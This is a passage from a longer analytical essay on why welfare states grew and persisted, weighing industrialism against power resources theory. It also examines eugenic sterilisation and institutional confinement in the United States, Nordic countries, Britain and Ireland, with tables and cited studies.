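The economist Clark Kerr and three colleagues argued in *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960) that industrialisation makes societies more alike, whatever their history or politics. Other scholars applied this logic of industrialism to welfare. An old man on a farm can mend tools, mind children and eat with his family, but in a city he lives on a wage, and when he can no longer earn it his children may not have the room or money to keep him. Industrialisation leaves many old, sick and disabled people without a living, and longer lives add to their number. But growth also gives governments the revenue to support them and the officials to deliver the money.

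In *The Welfare State and Equality* (1975), the sociologist Harold Wilensky compared 64 countries and found that richer ones spent a larger share of their income on social security, mainly because they had more old people and longer-established programmes. Political ideology made little difference. Wilensky called economic growth and its effects on population and bureaucracy "the root causes of the general emergence of the welfare state".

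Kerr and Wilensky argued that an industrial society has a problem, such as how to support old workers, and the money to solve it. Their argument didn't require wealth to make elites kinder, as Hume had hoped it would. But an elite that can afford to support old workers can also leave them to starve, and the theory doesn't explain why it would choose to pay. English ratepayers cut poor relief in the nineteenth century, even though they had more money and more wage earners around them than ever before.

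The timing of the first laws is another difficulty. In a comparison of 59 countries cited by Quadagno, David Collier and Richard Messick found that the least developed had started social security when less than 5 percent of their workers were in industry and incomes were less than $51 a head. They suggested that governments in late-developing countries saw social insurance as an easy way to tax people and weaken labour movements. But a first law may cover only a few clerks and soldiers, so their result is better evidence of when welfare states begin than of how large they become.

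### Power resources theory

In the late 1970s the sociologists Walter Korpi and John Stephens offered a rival explanation, that welfare states grow with the strength of unions and left-wing parties. Gøsta Esping-Andersen soon developed it. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, defines power resources as the ability to reward or punish others, which is very close to leverage. An employer's main resource is capital, and one person can own a vast amount of it, but a worker has only his own labour, so workers become powerful mainly by acting together.

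The people who face the greatest risks usually have the least to fall back on. In Sweden in 1990, for example, unemployment among unskilled workers was more than four times as high as among senior salaried staff. A senior engineer can save or buy private insurance, while a labourer gains more if the state insures everyone. The labourer also has more influence in politics than in the market, because each person gets one vote regardless of wealth. Korpi therefore expected workers to use politics to change what they got from the market.

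Until 1932, Sweden had lost more working days to strikes and lockouts, relative to its workforce, than any other country. The Social Democrats took office that year and governed almost without a break until 1976, and strikes became rare after the war. Korpi found equally large falls in industrial conflict only in Norway and Austria, the only other countries where social democrats established themselves in government for decades. Workers in all three countries had become stronger, and could win through Parliament much of what they had once gone on strike for.

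### How to score a welfare state

Wilensky had measured welfare states by how much they spent. Esping-Andersen objected in *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990) that a government can spend heavily without doing much for ordinary workers, as Austria did by paying generous benefits to its civil servants. He proposed measuring decommodification instead, meaning how far people can maintain an acceptable standard of living without selling their labour. Someone who can live on sickness or unemployment benefit can more easily refuse dangerous work or bad pay.

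Esping-Andersen scored pensions, sickness benefit and unemployment benefit in 18 rich democracies in 1980. For sickness and unemployment, he looked at the share of a normal wage the benefit replaced, how long people had to work before they qualified, how many days they waited for the first payment, and how long payments lasted. He gave each feature one, two or three points, depending on how the country compared with the others. He doubled the points for the share of the wage replaced, because he thought it mattered most, and multiplied the total by the share of the workforce the scheme covered.

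Suppose a country's unemployment benefit scores three points for its replacement rate, two for the qualifying period, two for the waiting days and one for duration. The replacement rate counts double, so the total is 11. If the scheme covers 80 percent of the workforce, the total is multiplied by 0.8, giving a final score of 8.8. For pensions, Esping-Andersen used the minimum and standard amounts, the years of contributions required and the share of the cost that workers paid themselves. He then added the scores for the three programmes.

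| Country | Decommodification score, 1980 |
|---|---|
| Australia | 13.0 |
| United States | 13.8 |
| Britain | 23.4 |
| France | 27.5 |
| West Germany | 27.7 |
| Netherlands | 32.4 |
| Denmark | 38.1 |
| Norway | 38.3 |
| Sweden | 39.1 |

The United States was one of the richest countries on the list but came second from the bottom, partly because it had no national sickness benefit and scored zero for it. Esping-Andersen grouped it with the other English-speaking countries as liberal welfare states, which gave modest benefits and left better-off people to insure themselves. Conservative welfare states, such as West Germany and France, tied benefits to a person's occupation and past earnings. The social democratic states of Scandinavia offered generous benefits to nearly everyone.

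The scores look more exact than they are, since two countries with almost the same benefit can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. They are also based on the assumption that people have a wage to replace. As Campillo and Sola (2020) recount in *Power Resources Theory*, feminist scholars objected that many women worked unpaid at home and depended on a husband rather than an employer. For these women, a job could be the route to independence. They had no employer to strike against, but they could vote and organise. Later studies found that childcare and support for single mothers depended largely on how strong women's movements were and whether they were allied with left-wing parties.

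### What the comparisons found

Most studies in the 1970s found that labour mattered more than growth. Shalev (1983), in *The Social Democratic Model and Beyond*, reviewed about half a dozen, and almost all found that the strength of left-wing parties had mattered more than other plausible influences, including economic growth. But some measured this strength by votes, others by seats or years in office, and they differed on whether to count Communists. Such choices can easily change the result when there are fewer than twenty countries to compare.

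Later research has had better data. Huber and Stephens, in *Revisiting van Kersbergen's contrast of Christian democratic vs. social democratic social policy*, used a yearly index of how generous each country's pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits were. For each country, they added up the left's share of the governing parties' seats in every year since 1945, so 20 years of purely left-wing government scored 20. Their main test covered 797 country-years and allowed for income per head, union membership, trade, immigration and the voting system, among other things.

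Each year of left-wing government was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a point in the index, or about five points over 20 years. For scale, the simplest model predicts about 25 points for a country that had never had a left-wing or Christian Democratic government. Income per head had no significant relation to the index. Neither did union membership, probably because countries with strong unions also tended to elect left-wing governments. Richer countries did do more for working parents, through childcare and parental leave, but left-wing government mattered there too.

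Wilensky could still be right about why rich and poor countries differ. Huber and Stephens compared countries that could all afford generous benefits, whereas his 64 countries included many that could not. Growth explains well why every rich democracy has a large welfare state and why poor countries don't have one like Sweden's. But it doesn't explain well why an injured or unemployed worker was so much safer in Sweden than in the equally rich United States, and the strength of the left explains that difference much better.

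Even the first of these conclusions overstates the role of growth if it leaves out the vote. Most people in the rich democracies could vote by the time their welfare states expanded, so nobody can tell from these countries alone what their elites would have done without elections. Dictatorships and communist governments also introduced social insurance, as Quadagno notes, which shows that competitive elections were not essential. But those governments also depended on their workers and had reason to fear them.

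Widespread support for the left at elections was also not enough. Between 1945 and 1990, left-wing parties won an average of 47 percent of the vote in Australia and 49 percent in Norway, but by Korpi's count they held 34 percent of cabinet posts in Australia and 74 percent in Norway. He thinks the electoral system explains much of the difference. Norway gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, while systems like Australia's helped centre-right parties to dominate government. By 1980, Norway's decommodification score was almost three times Australia's.

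### Did employers want social insurance?

From the 1990s, some scholars argued that Korpi had been wrong to treat employers as opponents of the welfare state. The political scientist Peter Swenson concluded from Swedish and American history that employers had supported much of it, often in alliance with workers in their own industries. Isabela Mares, who studied France and Germany, thought that companies that need specialised skills may want the government to provide unemployment benefits, because workers are more willing to learn those skills if they know they would be supported after losing their jobs. A worker who spends three years learning to run one company's machines may have no skills that other employers want if the company closes.

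Korpi replied that this confused wanting a reform with accepting it. He distinguished protagonists, who first propose a benefit, from consenters, who accept it later, and antagonists, who keep resisting it. An employer who supports a pension bill that will pass anyway, perhaps to make it cheaper, is a consenter. Korpi pointed out that Swenson and Mares had themselves found that employers were rarely the first to propose a benefit.

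He also tested the argument that employers built the welfare state to protect specialised skills. If they had, unemployment benefit should have been the best benefit in countries such as Germany and Sweden, where firms rely on those skills most. Employers ought to have minded accident insurance least, because injuries at work cause resentment and every firm in a dangerous trade faces the same problem. Unemployment benefit is worse for them because it lets workers hold out for higher pay.

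| Benefit | Average order of introduction in Europe (1 = first) | Share of wage replaced where firms rely on specialised skills | Share replaced in liberal economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work accident | 1.2 | 71% | 56% |
| Sickness | 2.2 | 65% | 28% |
| Unemployment | 2.8 | 47% | 31% |

The replacement rates are 1950–1990 averages for a single worker on a typical factory wage who is off work for 26 weeks. They follow the order Korpi predicted. But unemployment benefit was still higher where specialised skills mattered more, as Mares would expect, so the figures don't rule out some influence from employers.

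Historical records show a good deal of resistance from employers. When French legislators planned compulsory insurance in the 1920s, small and large employers united against it, and some paid for press campaigns. Archival historians have found that the heads of Sweden's five largest multinational companies formed a private club in 1933 to help drive the Social Democrats from office. From 1942 a wider circle of business leaders secretly channelled money to the Conservatives and Liberals. This evidence counts against Swenson's earlier view that Swedish employers had largely made their peace with the Social Democrats in the 1930s.

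The Swedish Conservatives began to accept welfare reforms after voters punished them. After their share of the vote almost halved between 1930 and 1944, they dropped their traditional resistance to costly reforms and backed a better pension for everyone. They fought the next large pension reform, which passed by a single vote in 1959, and campaigned in the 1960 election on a promise to dismantle it. They lost badly, and the parties did not fight over social reform for about two decades afterwards.

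Korpi's argument is stronger, at least on Sweden. But we can't judge how hard a law's opponents would have fought from who first proposed it. If Swedish employers stood to lose less from social insurance than American ones did, Swedish workers needed less power to get it, and counting years in office overstates their influence. Neither account depends on employers being generous. In Mares's account, employers insure workers because they need their skills, so they would have no reason to insure someone whose skills they didn't need.

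### Christian Democrats and trustworthy officials

Christian Democratic parties, like left-wing parties, built large welfare states. In Huber and Stephens's main test, 20 years of Christian Democratic government was associated with a rise of almost three points in the benefit index, a little over half the effect of left-wing government. Most of these parties had roots in the Catholic Church, and they drew votes from workers, farmers and employers. Catholic thinkers had long been wary of unrestrained capitalism, so the parties adopted their policies partly out of conviction.

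Competition with the left also played a part. Korpi describes how churches and governments had encouraged Christian parties to keep workers away from socialism. In West Germany, the Christian Democrats faced a Social Democratic Party that could replace them, and they expanded benefits. In Italy, the Christian Democrats led every government for decades because the Cold War made the large Communist Party unacceptable as a partner. Italy's basic unemployment benefit shrank to less than a tenth of the wage between 1947 and 1985. Italian Christian Democrats had much the same religious tradition as the German ones but less reason to fear losing power to the left.

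The political scientists Bo Rothstein, Marcus Samanni and Jan Teorell raised a different objection in 2012. Even a poor worker may prefer to keep his wages if officials steal contributions or demand bribes. Using data on 18 rich countries from 1984 to 2000, they found that welfare states were more generous where government was honest and impartial. Labour's strength also had a larger effect in those countries. This suggests that workers still needed political power, and that honest administration helped them turn it into benefits.

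### What happened when unions shrank?

If benefits depended on the current strength of unions, they should have collapsed after 1980. In *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* (2025), the OECD reports that union members fell from 30 percent of workers in 1985 to 15 percent in 2023–24. Only a few countries, notably Iceland and Belgium, escaped the decline. In the United States, CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* reports about 14.7 million members, three million fewer than in 1983, although the workforce is now much larger. In the American private sector, 5.9 percent of workers now belong to a union.

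Social spending did not fall with union membership. It rose from about 20 to 23 percent of GDP across the OECD when the pandemic began in 2020, according to Healthcare Business International's *Covid led to massive boost in social spending*. The average has since fallen to 21 percent, with Austria at almost 32 percent and Ireland at 14.

Part of the explanation is that more people needed help. Brooks and Manza (2004) found in a draft paper, *Welfare State Persistence in OECD Democracies*, that spending in 17 countries mostly held steady or grew between 1980 and 2000. Germany's rose by seven percentage points of GDP, but they attributed almost four-fifths of the increase to unemployment, ageing and the growing number of women in paid work. Irish spending fell in the 1990s mainly because more people found jobs. Wilensky's theory explains changes like these rather well.

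A government can also spend more in total while giving each person less. Korpi and Joakim Palme showed in 2003 that many countries made large cuts to sickness, accident and unemployment benefits between 1975 and 1995. Such cuts were less likely when left-wing parties were in the cabinet. Huber and Stephens concluded in a 2001 book that power resources were no longer decisive after the postwar expansion, but they later found that the politics behind new benefits had been much the same before and after 1990.

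### Why cuts are hard to make

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in the 1990s that welfare states create groups of recipients who defend them, so a programme that unions fought for can survive long after the unions have weakened. If a government took $1,000 a year from each of a million pensioners to cut taxes by $10 a year for each of a hundred million people, the sums would be equal, but the pensioners would remember their loss at the next election and few taxpayers would notice their gain. Politicians who want to save money therefore try to delay cuts, hide them or make someone else take the blame.

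Denmark provided a test of this between 1982 and 1993, when centre-right parties governed a country with one of the world's most generous welfare states. Power resources theory implied that they would give private insurance a larger role. Instead, *The Danish Welfare State under Bourgeois Reign* (Green-Pedersen 1999) found that welfare spending grew by about 20 percent after inflation and stayed near 37 percent of GDP, by a broad definition. The government largely froze unemployment and sickness benefits for three years early on, but later raised them again. The basic state pension rose by 17 percent in real terms for married couples and 8 percent for single people.

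To pay for this, ministers chose measures that few voters would notice. They taxed the returns on private pension funds, which raised money immediately but would reduce pensions only decades later. By one calculation, a saver aged 30 in 1988 would have a private pension more than 20 percent lower, relative to earnings, than someone in their late fifties. Ministers also pressed local councils to hold down spending on services, so councillors took some of the blame.

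Green-Pedersen concluded that the centre-right governments feared the voters, since even most of their own supporters favoured the welfare state. They also lacked a majority and often needed the Social Democrats to pass their budgets. Danish unions, meanwhile, remained strong. They helped to run unemployment insurance, which gave workers a reason to join, and VoxEU's *Trade unions, employer organisations, and collective bargaining in OECD countries* places Denmark among the few countries where more than half of workers were still members in 2015. Denmark therefore shows only what happened when the left lost office while unions remained strong.

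Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza gave public opinion a larger role, arguing in *Why Do Welfare States Persist?* that welfare states last because people go on supporting them. In a related 2006 article, they compared social spending in 15 countries with surveys that asked whether the government should provide jobs and reduce income differences. Spending was higher where more people said yes, especially outside the English-speaking countries and Japan.

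Brooks and Manza's finding that public opinion affects welfare spending proved fragile. Breznau (2015), in *The Missing Main Effect of Welfare State Regimes*, noticed that their model required the two groups of countries to have the same spending when public opinion was average. When he removed that restriction, the effect of opinion disappeared in 99.5 percent of more than 800 versions of the test. Weakliem (2016), in a comment with the same title, agreed that the restriction was a mistake but pointed out that Brooks and Manza had put Japan with the English-speaking countries partly because it spent little. When he grouped countries by legal tradition instead, only Japan changed groups, and the effect returned.

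A finding that depends on where one country is placed is weak evidence. Weakliem himself warned that the 43 observations amounted to only about 15 independent cases. Public opinion plausibly still matters, since cuts are unpopular almost everywhere. In an OECD survey, only 5 percent of people wanted their government to intervene less. But a government that follows public opinion because it fears losing an election is responding to voters' power over it.

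### Recent cuts and expansions

The period since 1980 therefore doesn't show how elites treat people who have lost all their leverage. Workers lost much of their power to bargain through unions, but they and most people on benefits kept the vote, and the state still depended on their work and taxes. Pensions, the largest item of social spending, go to people who vote in large numbers, and nearly everyone else expects to draw one some day.

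Recent decisions in Britain show how much political pressure can matter. In 2024 the new Labour government took a winter fuel payment away from about ten million pensioners. After an outcry and heavy losses in local elections, it gave the payment back to most of them in 2025. That summer it also dropped its main planned cut to disability benefits when more than 120 of its MPs threatened to rebel. But it still roughly halved an extra payment for people too ill to work, starting in April 2026. That cut mostly affected new claimants, who were not yet receiving the payment and so had none to defend.

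In May 2025 Denmark's parliament voted to raise the country's pension age to 70, but only from 2040, so nobody close to retirement had to work longer. That December France's parliament suspended an unpopular rise in the pension age from 62 to 64.

The United States made much larger cuts in July 2025, when Congress passed a law reducing spending on food aid and on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would leave about 10 million more people without health insurance by 2034. The same law gave many people over 65 a new tax deduction of up to $6,000. Poor Americans can vote, but they do so less often than pensioners. States do not have to enforce the main work requirement for Medicaid until January 2027, two months after the midterm elections.

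One British decision fits this pattern less easily. In November 2025 the government announced that in April 2026 it would abolish a rule that denied most poor families extra support for a third or later child. Children can't vote, and relatively few voters had three or more children. The children's parents had some influence, as did the charities and Labour MPs who campaigned on the children's behalf, but most of the campaigners had nothing to gain personally.

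Even the most generous welfare states could be brutal to people who had no such allies. Sweden had the highest score in Esping-Andersen's table, yet while it was building these benefits it sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of them under pressure from officials.

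## Why did wealthy democracies sterilise and confine their weakest citizens?

Between 1907 and the late 1970s, doctors in more than thirty American states, two Canadian provinces and all five Nordic countries sterilised people whom officials considered unfit to have children. Most of these places were rich for their time, and most of their adults could vote. Many of the people sterilised had almost no leverage, because they lived in institutions whose staff decided when they could leave.

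### The eugenic argument

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human race by selective breeding. His followers believed that people inherited low intelligence, mental illness, criminality and even poverty. Poor families had more children than educated ones, and charity and medicine kept alive many who would once have died young. Eugenicists concluded that each generation would be less capable than the last, and that taxpayers would have to support more and more dependants.

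Eugenicists proposed to stop the "unfit" from having children by confining them during their fertile years or sterilising them. Sterilisation was much cheaper, because the patient could then go home and earn a living.

### Who decided, and what counted as consent

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. Most American laws applied to people in state asylums, prisons and homes for the "feeble-minded", a vague official term for people thought to have a mild intellectual disability. The head of the institution usually proposed the operation, and a board approved it. North Carolina also let social workers propose it for people living at home.

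California's 1909 law let officials sterilise patients without consent. *Mexican Americans Sterilized Disproportionately in California Institutions, Study Says* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2013) describes the case of a girl, given the pseudonym Minelva, who had been raped and had repeatedly run away from state homes. Doctors diagnosed her as a sexually deviant "high moron", and in 1936, when she was 16, they ordered her sterilisation over her parents' religious objections.

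Swedish law let doctors sterilise people without consent if they judged them incapable of giving it. Everyone else had to sign an application, but officials could require a signature before allowing an abortion or release from an institution. Maria Nordin signed in 1943 so that she could leave a reform school. Her teachers had thought her slow because she needed glasses and could not read the blackboard.

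### Carrie Buck

Virginia's sterilisation law of March 1924 had more safeguards than most. The superintendent of a state institution had to petition its board and notify the inmate and a guardian. The inmate could attend the hearing and appeal to the courts. Officials at the State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded wanted a court to uphold the law before they used it, and they chose 17-year-old Carrie Buck as the test case.

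Buck had lived with foster parents, John and Alice Dobbs, since she was three. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* says the authorities had committed her mother, Emma, to the Colony in 1920, calling her a "low grade moron" and promiscuous. In 1923 Carrie became pregnant. She said Alice Dobbs's nephew had raped her. The Dobbses had her committed to the Colony and kept her baby, Vivian.

The Colony's case for sterilising Carrie Buck depended on showing that her supposed defect ran in the family. A social worker who had seen Buck's daughter Vivian at about six months old testified that the baby did not seem quite normal. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) showed that Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a friend of the Colony's officials and had sat on its board. He called no witnesses and barely challenged the Colony's. Buck's good school record could have helped her.

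In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise Carrie Buck by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a nation which could ask its best citizens to die in war could ask smaller sacrifices of those who "sap the strength of the State". He compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Buck's side had objected that the law covered only inmates of state institutions. Holmes replied that releasing sterilised inmates would make room for others, so the law would reach more people in time.

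The Colony sterilised Buck that October. Its doctors also sterilised her younger sister, Doris. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, they told Doris the operation was for appendicitis, and she did not learn the truth for years. Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died of an intestinal illness at eight.

Buck had a hearing, a guardian, a lawyer and three appeals, but the people who wanted to sterilise her had chosen her lawyer. Her legal rights gave her very little leverage because she had no money or allies to help her use them.

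### How many people, and who they were

Broberg, Hansen and colleagues (1996) compiled totals for the Nordic countries in *Eugenics and the Welfare State*. The table also includes American and Canadian figures, with each total divided by the population around 1950.

| Place | Years of the law | People sterilised | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the late 1970s | 60,000–70,000 | 0.4–0.5 |
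| California alone | 1909–1979 | 20,000 | 1.9 |
| Alberta | 1928–1972 | 2,800 | 3 |
| Denmark | 1929–1967 | 11,000 | 2.6 |
| Norway | 1934–1977 | 41,000 | 12 |
| Sweden | 1934–1976 | 63,000 | 9 |

The lower American figure comes from the University of Michigan's *Latinos disproportionately sterilized for decades in California*, and the higher one from Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. The Nordic dates are from nordics.info's *Eugenics in the Nordic countries*.

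The Nordic totals also include many people who wanted the operation, especially in later years, when mothers of large families used it as birth control. A Swedish government inquiry concluded in 2000 that officials had forced about 21,000 people to have it and pressed another 6,000 into signing for it. Even counting only these 27,000, Sweden sterilised nearly 4 people per 1,000, several times the American rate.

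Women made up more than 90 percent of those sterilised in Sweden and about 85 percent in North Carolina. Officials often took an illegitimate child as evidence that the mother was mentally deficient, but seldom looked for the father. Women were a smaller majority in Alberta, where Indigenous people made up about 3 percent of the population but 6 percent of the cases before the eugenics board.

In *Disproportionate Sterilization of Latinos Under California's Eugenic Sterilization Program, 1920–1945*, Novak, Lira and colleagues (2018) examined 17,362 forms recommending patients for sterilisation. They identified Latino patients by their Spanish surnames and used the census to estimate how many Latino and other patients each institution held. Latino men were 23 percent more likely to be sterilised than other male patients, and Latina women 59 percent more likely than other female patients. An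 article by Michigan Medicine gives a higher figure, 2.65 times the rate of the whole institutional population. The lower estimates are safer because they compare patients of the same sex. They also leave out any bias in who entered an institution.

Some families resisted. *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization* (Lira and Stern, 2014) describes how Sara Rosas Garcia went to court in 1939 to stop California from sterilising her daughter Andrea, but lost.

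### Was it only a scientific mistake?

Sterilising people without their consent is predation even if the official sincerely expects it to do good. But an optimist can argue that the practice came from bad science, and that wealthy societies gave it up once they learned better. If so, better education would protect the powerless even if they never gained any leverage.

Geneticists knew early on that sterilisation would work slowly. Many eugenicists thought that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, meaning that a person had to inherit a copy from both parents to be affected. Suppose a share q of all copies of the gene are faulty. The share of people affected is then q², and many more people carry one faulty copy without knowing it. If no affected person has children, only these carriers pass the gene on, and its share in the next generation is

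q / (1 + q)

| People affected at the start | Fall after one generation | Generations needed to halve the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | about 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 41 |

In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated that getting rid of feeble-mindedness would take thousands of years. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, answered in 1924 that a 17 percent reduction in one generation was well worth achieving. Fisher's arithmetic was right, but it assumed that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness, which doctors often diagnosed from poverty, poor schooling or an illegitimate child.

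In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association found no sound scientific basis for compulsory sterilisation. American states kept sterilising people for decades, and North Carolina performed most of its operations after 1945. In Sweden, the push for sterilisation seems to have come more from politicians than from scientists. Børdahl (2002) reports in *Sterilisering og velferdsstat* that researchers found the Swedish Society of Medicine had not driven the policy, and asked whether doctors had accepted it without checking the science.

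Officials also didn't apply their theory to everyone. Virginia's law exempted patients in private asylums, whose families could afford to pay. Oklahoma's law called for sterilising people convicted of three felonies, and it counted stealing chickens but not embezzlement. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1942 for treating such similar crimes so differently, but left *Buck v. Bell* in place. If officials had only been mistaken about heredity, they should have worried just as much about the children of rich families. Bad science made sterilisation look sensible, and the people sterilised could not make officials reconsider it.

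### Why did generous welfare states do this?

The Nordic Social Democrats had defended ordinary workers for decades, yet they supported sterilisation while building their welfare states. Nils Roll-Hansen called the Norwegian programme a form of social reform, and many of its supporters saw it that way.

Karl Kristian Steincke, the Social Democrat behind Denmark's 1933 welfare reform, had linked welfare and sterilisation in a 1920 book. He thought a humane society should care well for people who could not support themselves, but could afford to do so only if they had no children. Malthus had wanted to discourage the poor from having children by refusing them relief, whereas Steincke proposed to give them relief and sterilise some of them. In Sweden, Alva and Gunnar Myrdal argued in 1934 for generous help to families and for sterilising parents they considered unfit.

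A welfare state gives taxpayers a financial interest in other people's children. Once they pay for the food, schooling and perhaps lifelong care of a destitute woman's baby, they may begin to think they should have a say in whether she has another. Workers who contributed to the system could also resent people who only drew from it. After Sweden's sterilisation programme became a scandal in 1997, some journalists concluded that one of its main purposes had been to save money on social services, as Eurozine's *Sterilization in Norway* recounts.

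Sterilisation did not require a large welfare state, although plans for one gave reformers another reason to want it. Denmark and Sweden passed their laws before most welfare spending began, and American states with meagre benefits passed similar ones. Virginia's lawmakers argued that sterilised inmates could leave and support themselves. The Nordic countries also had Lutheran state churches that raised little opposition, and citizens who trusted officials.

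A single mother whom the welfare board called "asocial" could vote, but unlike a union member, she had no organisation to defend her, and she was usually too ashamed to complain in public.

### Why Britain confined people instead

Eugenics began in England, and Britain was as rich as any Nordic country in 1931, but Parliament never legalised eugenic sterilisation. That July, the Labour MP Archibald Church proposed a bill to allow voluntary sterilisation, which he hoped would lead to compulsory sterilisation. The House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against letting him introduce it.

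Another Labour MP, the doctor Hyacinth Morgan, led the opposition to the bill, which he called an assault on the working class. Many Labour MPs suspected that doctors would mostly apply the law to Labour voters. Pope Pius XI had also condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930, and Labour relied on Catholic votes in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow. In 1934 a government committee recommended voluntary sterilisation, but ministers did nothing. Wealth had little to do with this difference between Britain and Sweden. People at risk of sterilisation in Britain had powerful allies, some of whom feared for themselves.

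Those allies did much less to prevent confinement. Under the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, two doctors and a magistrate could send someone to an institution indefinitely. One ground for confining a woman judged "defective" was that she was receiving poor relief when she had an illegitimate child, and confinement was partly meant to keep her from having another. Only three MPs voted against the final bill. Officials reviewed each case after a year and then only every five years, and some people stayed for most of their lives.

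By the early 1950s British institutions held about 50,000 people under the act. Doctors also needed inmates who could work, because the more capable ones cleaned the wards, did the laundry and cared for other patients for little or no pay. Institutions therefore had a reason to keep the people who least needed to be there. The poor in England's workhouses, by contrast, could leave at short notice.

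The National Council for Civil Liberties began publicising such cases in 1947. In 1956 it helped Kathleen Rutty, whom officials had detained as a teenager, to challenge her confinement in the High Court. She won because officials had claimed she was "found neglected" when she was living in the care of a local authority. Officials had detained many others in the same way, and institutions soon released several thousand people. Parliament replaced the act in 1959.

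### Confinement at its height

The United States was the richest country in the world in 1955, when its mental hospitals were fullest. Harcourt (2006), in *From the Asylum to the Prison*, added their patients to the inmates of state and federal prisons for every year from 1928 to 2000. The combined rate was above 600 per 100,000 adults in most years from 1938 to 1960 and reached almost 640 in 1955. About three-quarters of these people were patients. Harcourt estimated the figures for 17 of the years from those of surrounding years and left out local jails, for which there were no reliable early records.

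Public mental hospitals held 41,000 patients in 1880 and more than 558,000 in 1955. Harcourt's *Reducing Mass Incarceration* (2011) notes that over 14,000 lived in one New York hospital. Many patients were seriously ill, and their families wanted a safe place for them when medicine had little to offer. But hospitals also took in old people with nowhere else to go, and visitors to the worst wards found patients naked, filthy and half-starved. Hospitals that gave so little care to patients who could not leave were neglecting as well as coercing them. Growing wealth paid for the hospitals but did not ensure decent treatment in them.

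Ireland confined a larger share of its people, although it was much poorer. *Mother and baby homes inquiry* (O'Sullivan and O'Donnell, 2021) gives the numbers for 1950. The last column shows those numbers divided by Ireland's population of just under three million.

| Institution | People held in 1950 | Per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospitals | 18,677 | 630 |
| County homes (former workhouses) | 8,585 | 290 |
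| Reformatory and industrial schools for children | 6,588 | 220 |
| Magdalen laundries | about 1,000 | 34 |
| Prisons and borstal | 521 | 18 |
| Mother and baby homes | about 430 | 15 |

The total is about 1.2 percent of the population and includes people in county homes who were simply old or sick. The same scholars' *Coercive Confinement in the Republic of Ireland* (2007) counts a little over 31,000 people for 1951, or about 1 percent. The psychiatric hospitals peaked at 742 patients per 100,000 residents in 1958, according to the Dublin Review of Books' *Unquiet Graves, Unsettled Accounts* (2014). The American rate in 1955, measured the same way, was about 340.

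Catholic orders ran the Magdalen laundries, where women worked without pay, some for years. The mother and baby homes took in unmarried women about to give birth. At one home, in Tuam, 796 children died between 1925 and 1961. But the state ran the psychiatric hospitals and county homes, which held more than three-quarters of the people in the table. About one psychiatric patient in twenty died each year.

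Irish families also used these institutions. Parents sent pregnant daughters away to protect the family's reputation, and some could not afford another child. The elite that controlled the institutions therefore had help from many people who were far from powerful. Women sent away by their families also lost the people most likely to defend them.

### What emptied the institutions?

Public mental hospitals in the United States had about 55,000 patients by 2000, a tenth of the number in 1955. The usual explanation is chlorpromazine, a drug that reached the market in 1954. Doctors had given it to more than two million people by 1956. It calmed severe psychosis, so more patients could live outside hospital. But Harcourt cites several scholars who think the drug did not reduce patient numbers much by itself. It mattered partly because it led politicians and the public to believe that mental illness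 was treatable.

Attitudes had already begun to change during the Second World War. Some conscientious objectors did their service in understaffed mental hospitals and told newspapers what they saw. *Life* magazine published photographs of the wards in 1946. Military doctors had also cited psychiatric or neurological grounds in rejecting about 12 percent of the men called up between 1942 and 1945, which made it harder to believe that mental illness occurred only in degenerate families.

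Money seems to have mattered more than sympathy in determining when states emptied their mental hospitals. States paid for these hospitals themselves, but from 1965 the federal government paid much of the cost of nursing-home care through Medicaid, which did not cover most patients in mental hospitals. A state could save money by moving an old patient to a nursing home, and states that used Medicaid more emptied their hospitals faster. Mechanic and Rochefort (1990), in *Deinstitutionalization*, report that by 1975 the number of patients had fallen 65 percent from its peak. Many patients had only moved to another institution, and the law professor Corinna Barrett Lain traces how some severely ill people later ended up in jails and prisons.

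Patients and their relatives forced other changes through the courts, and activists did so through protest. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled for Kenneth Donaldson, whom a Florida hospital had held for nearly fifteen years, and decided that a state could not simply confine a harmless person who was able to live safely outside. The same year, parents of children at Willowbrook, a squalid New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities, won a settlement that required the state to move most residents into the community. In 1977 disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed long-delayed rules against discrimination.

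The parents of children at Willowbrook had votes and lawyers, which their children lacked. Growing wealth also helped to free disabled people, because governments could now pay them an income and fund their care in ordinary houses. But campaigners often had to sue before officials would spend the money.

Ireland is better evidence that growing wealth reduces confinement. It grew much richer after 1960, and the number of people it confined fell to under 5,000 by 2002. O'Sullivan and O'Donnell rule out a shortage of money as the cause. They think people gradually stopped seeing poverty and sexual behaviour as good reasons to lock someone up. In 1973 the state also began to pay unmarried mothers an allowance, which gave them an alternative to an institution or adoption. The Journal reports that only 1,913 people were in Irish psychiatric units in 2022. But rising incomes coincided with smaller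 families, a weaker Church and a stronger women's movement, so nobody can say how much of the change incomes alone would have produced.

### Apologies and compensation

Governments usually apologised decades later, when many of the victims were dead. Sweden offered each survivor 175,000 kronor from 1999, two years after the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* made the programme a scandal. In Alberta, Leilani Muir won about 740,000 Canadian dollars in court in 1996. Hundreds of others then sued, and in 1998 the province tried to limit their compensation by overriding their constitutional rights. It dropped the plan within a day because of public outcry. Virginia apologised in 2002 and agreed in 2015 to pay each survivor 25,000 dollars.

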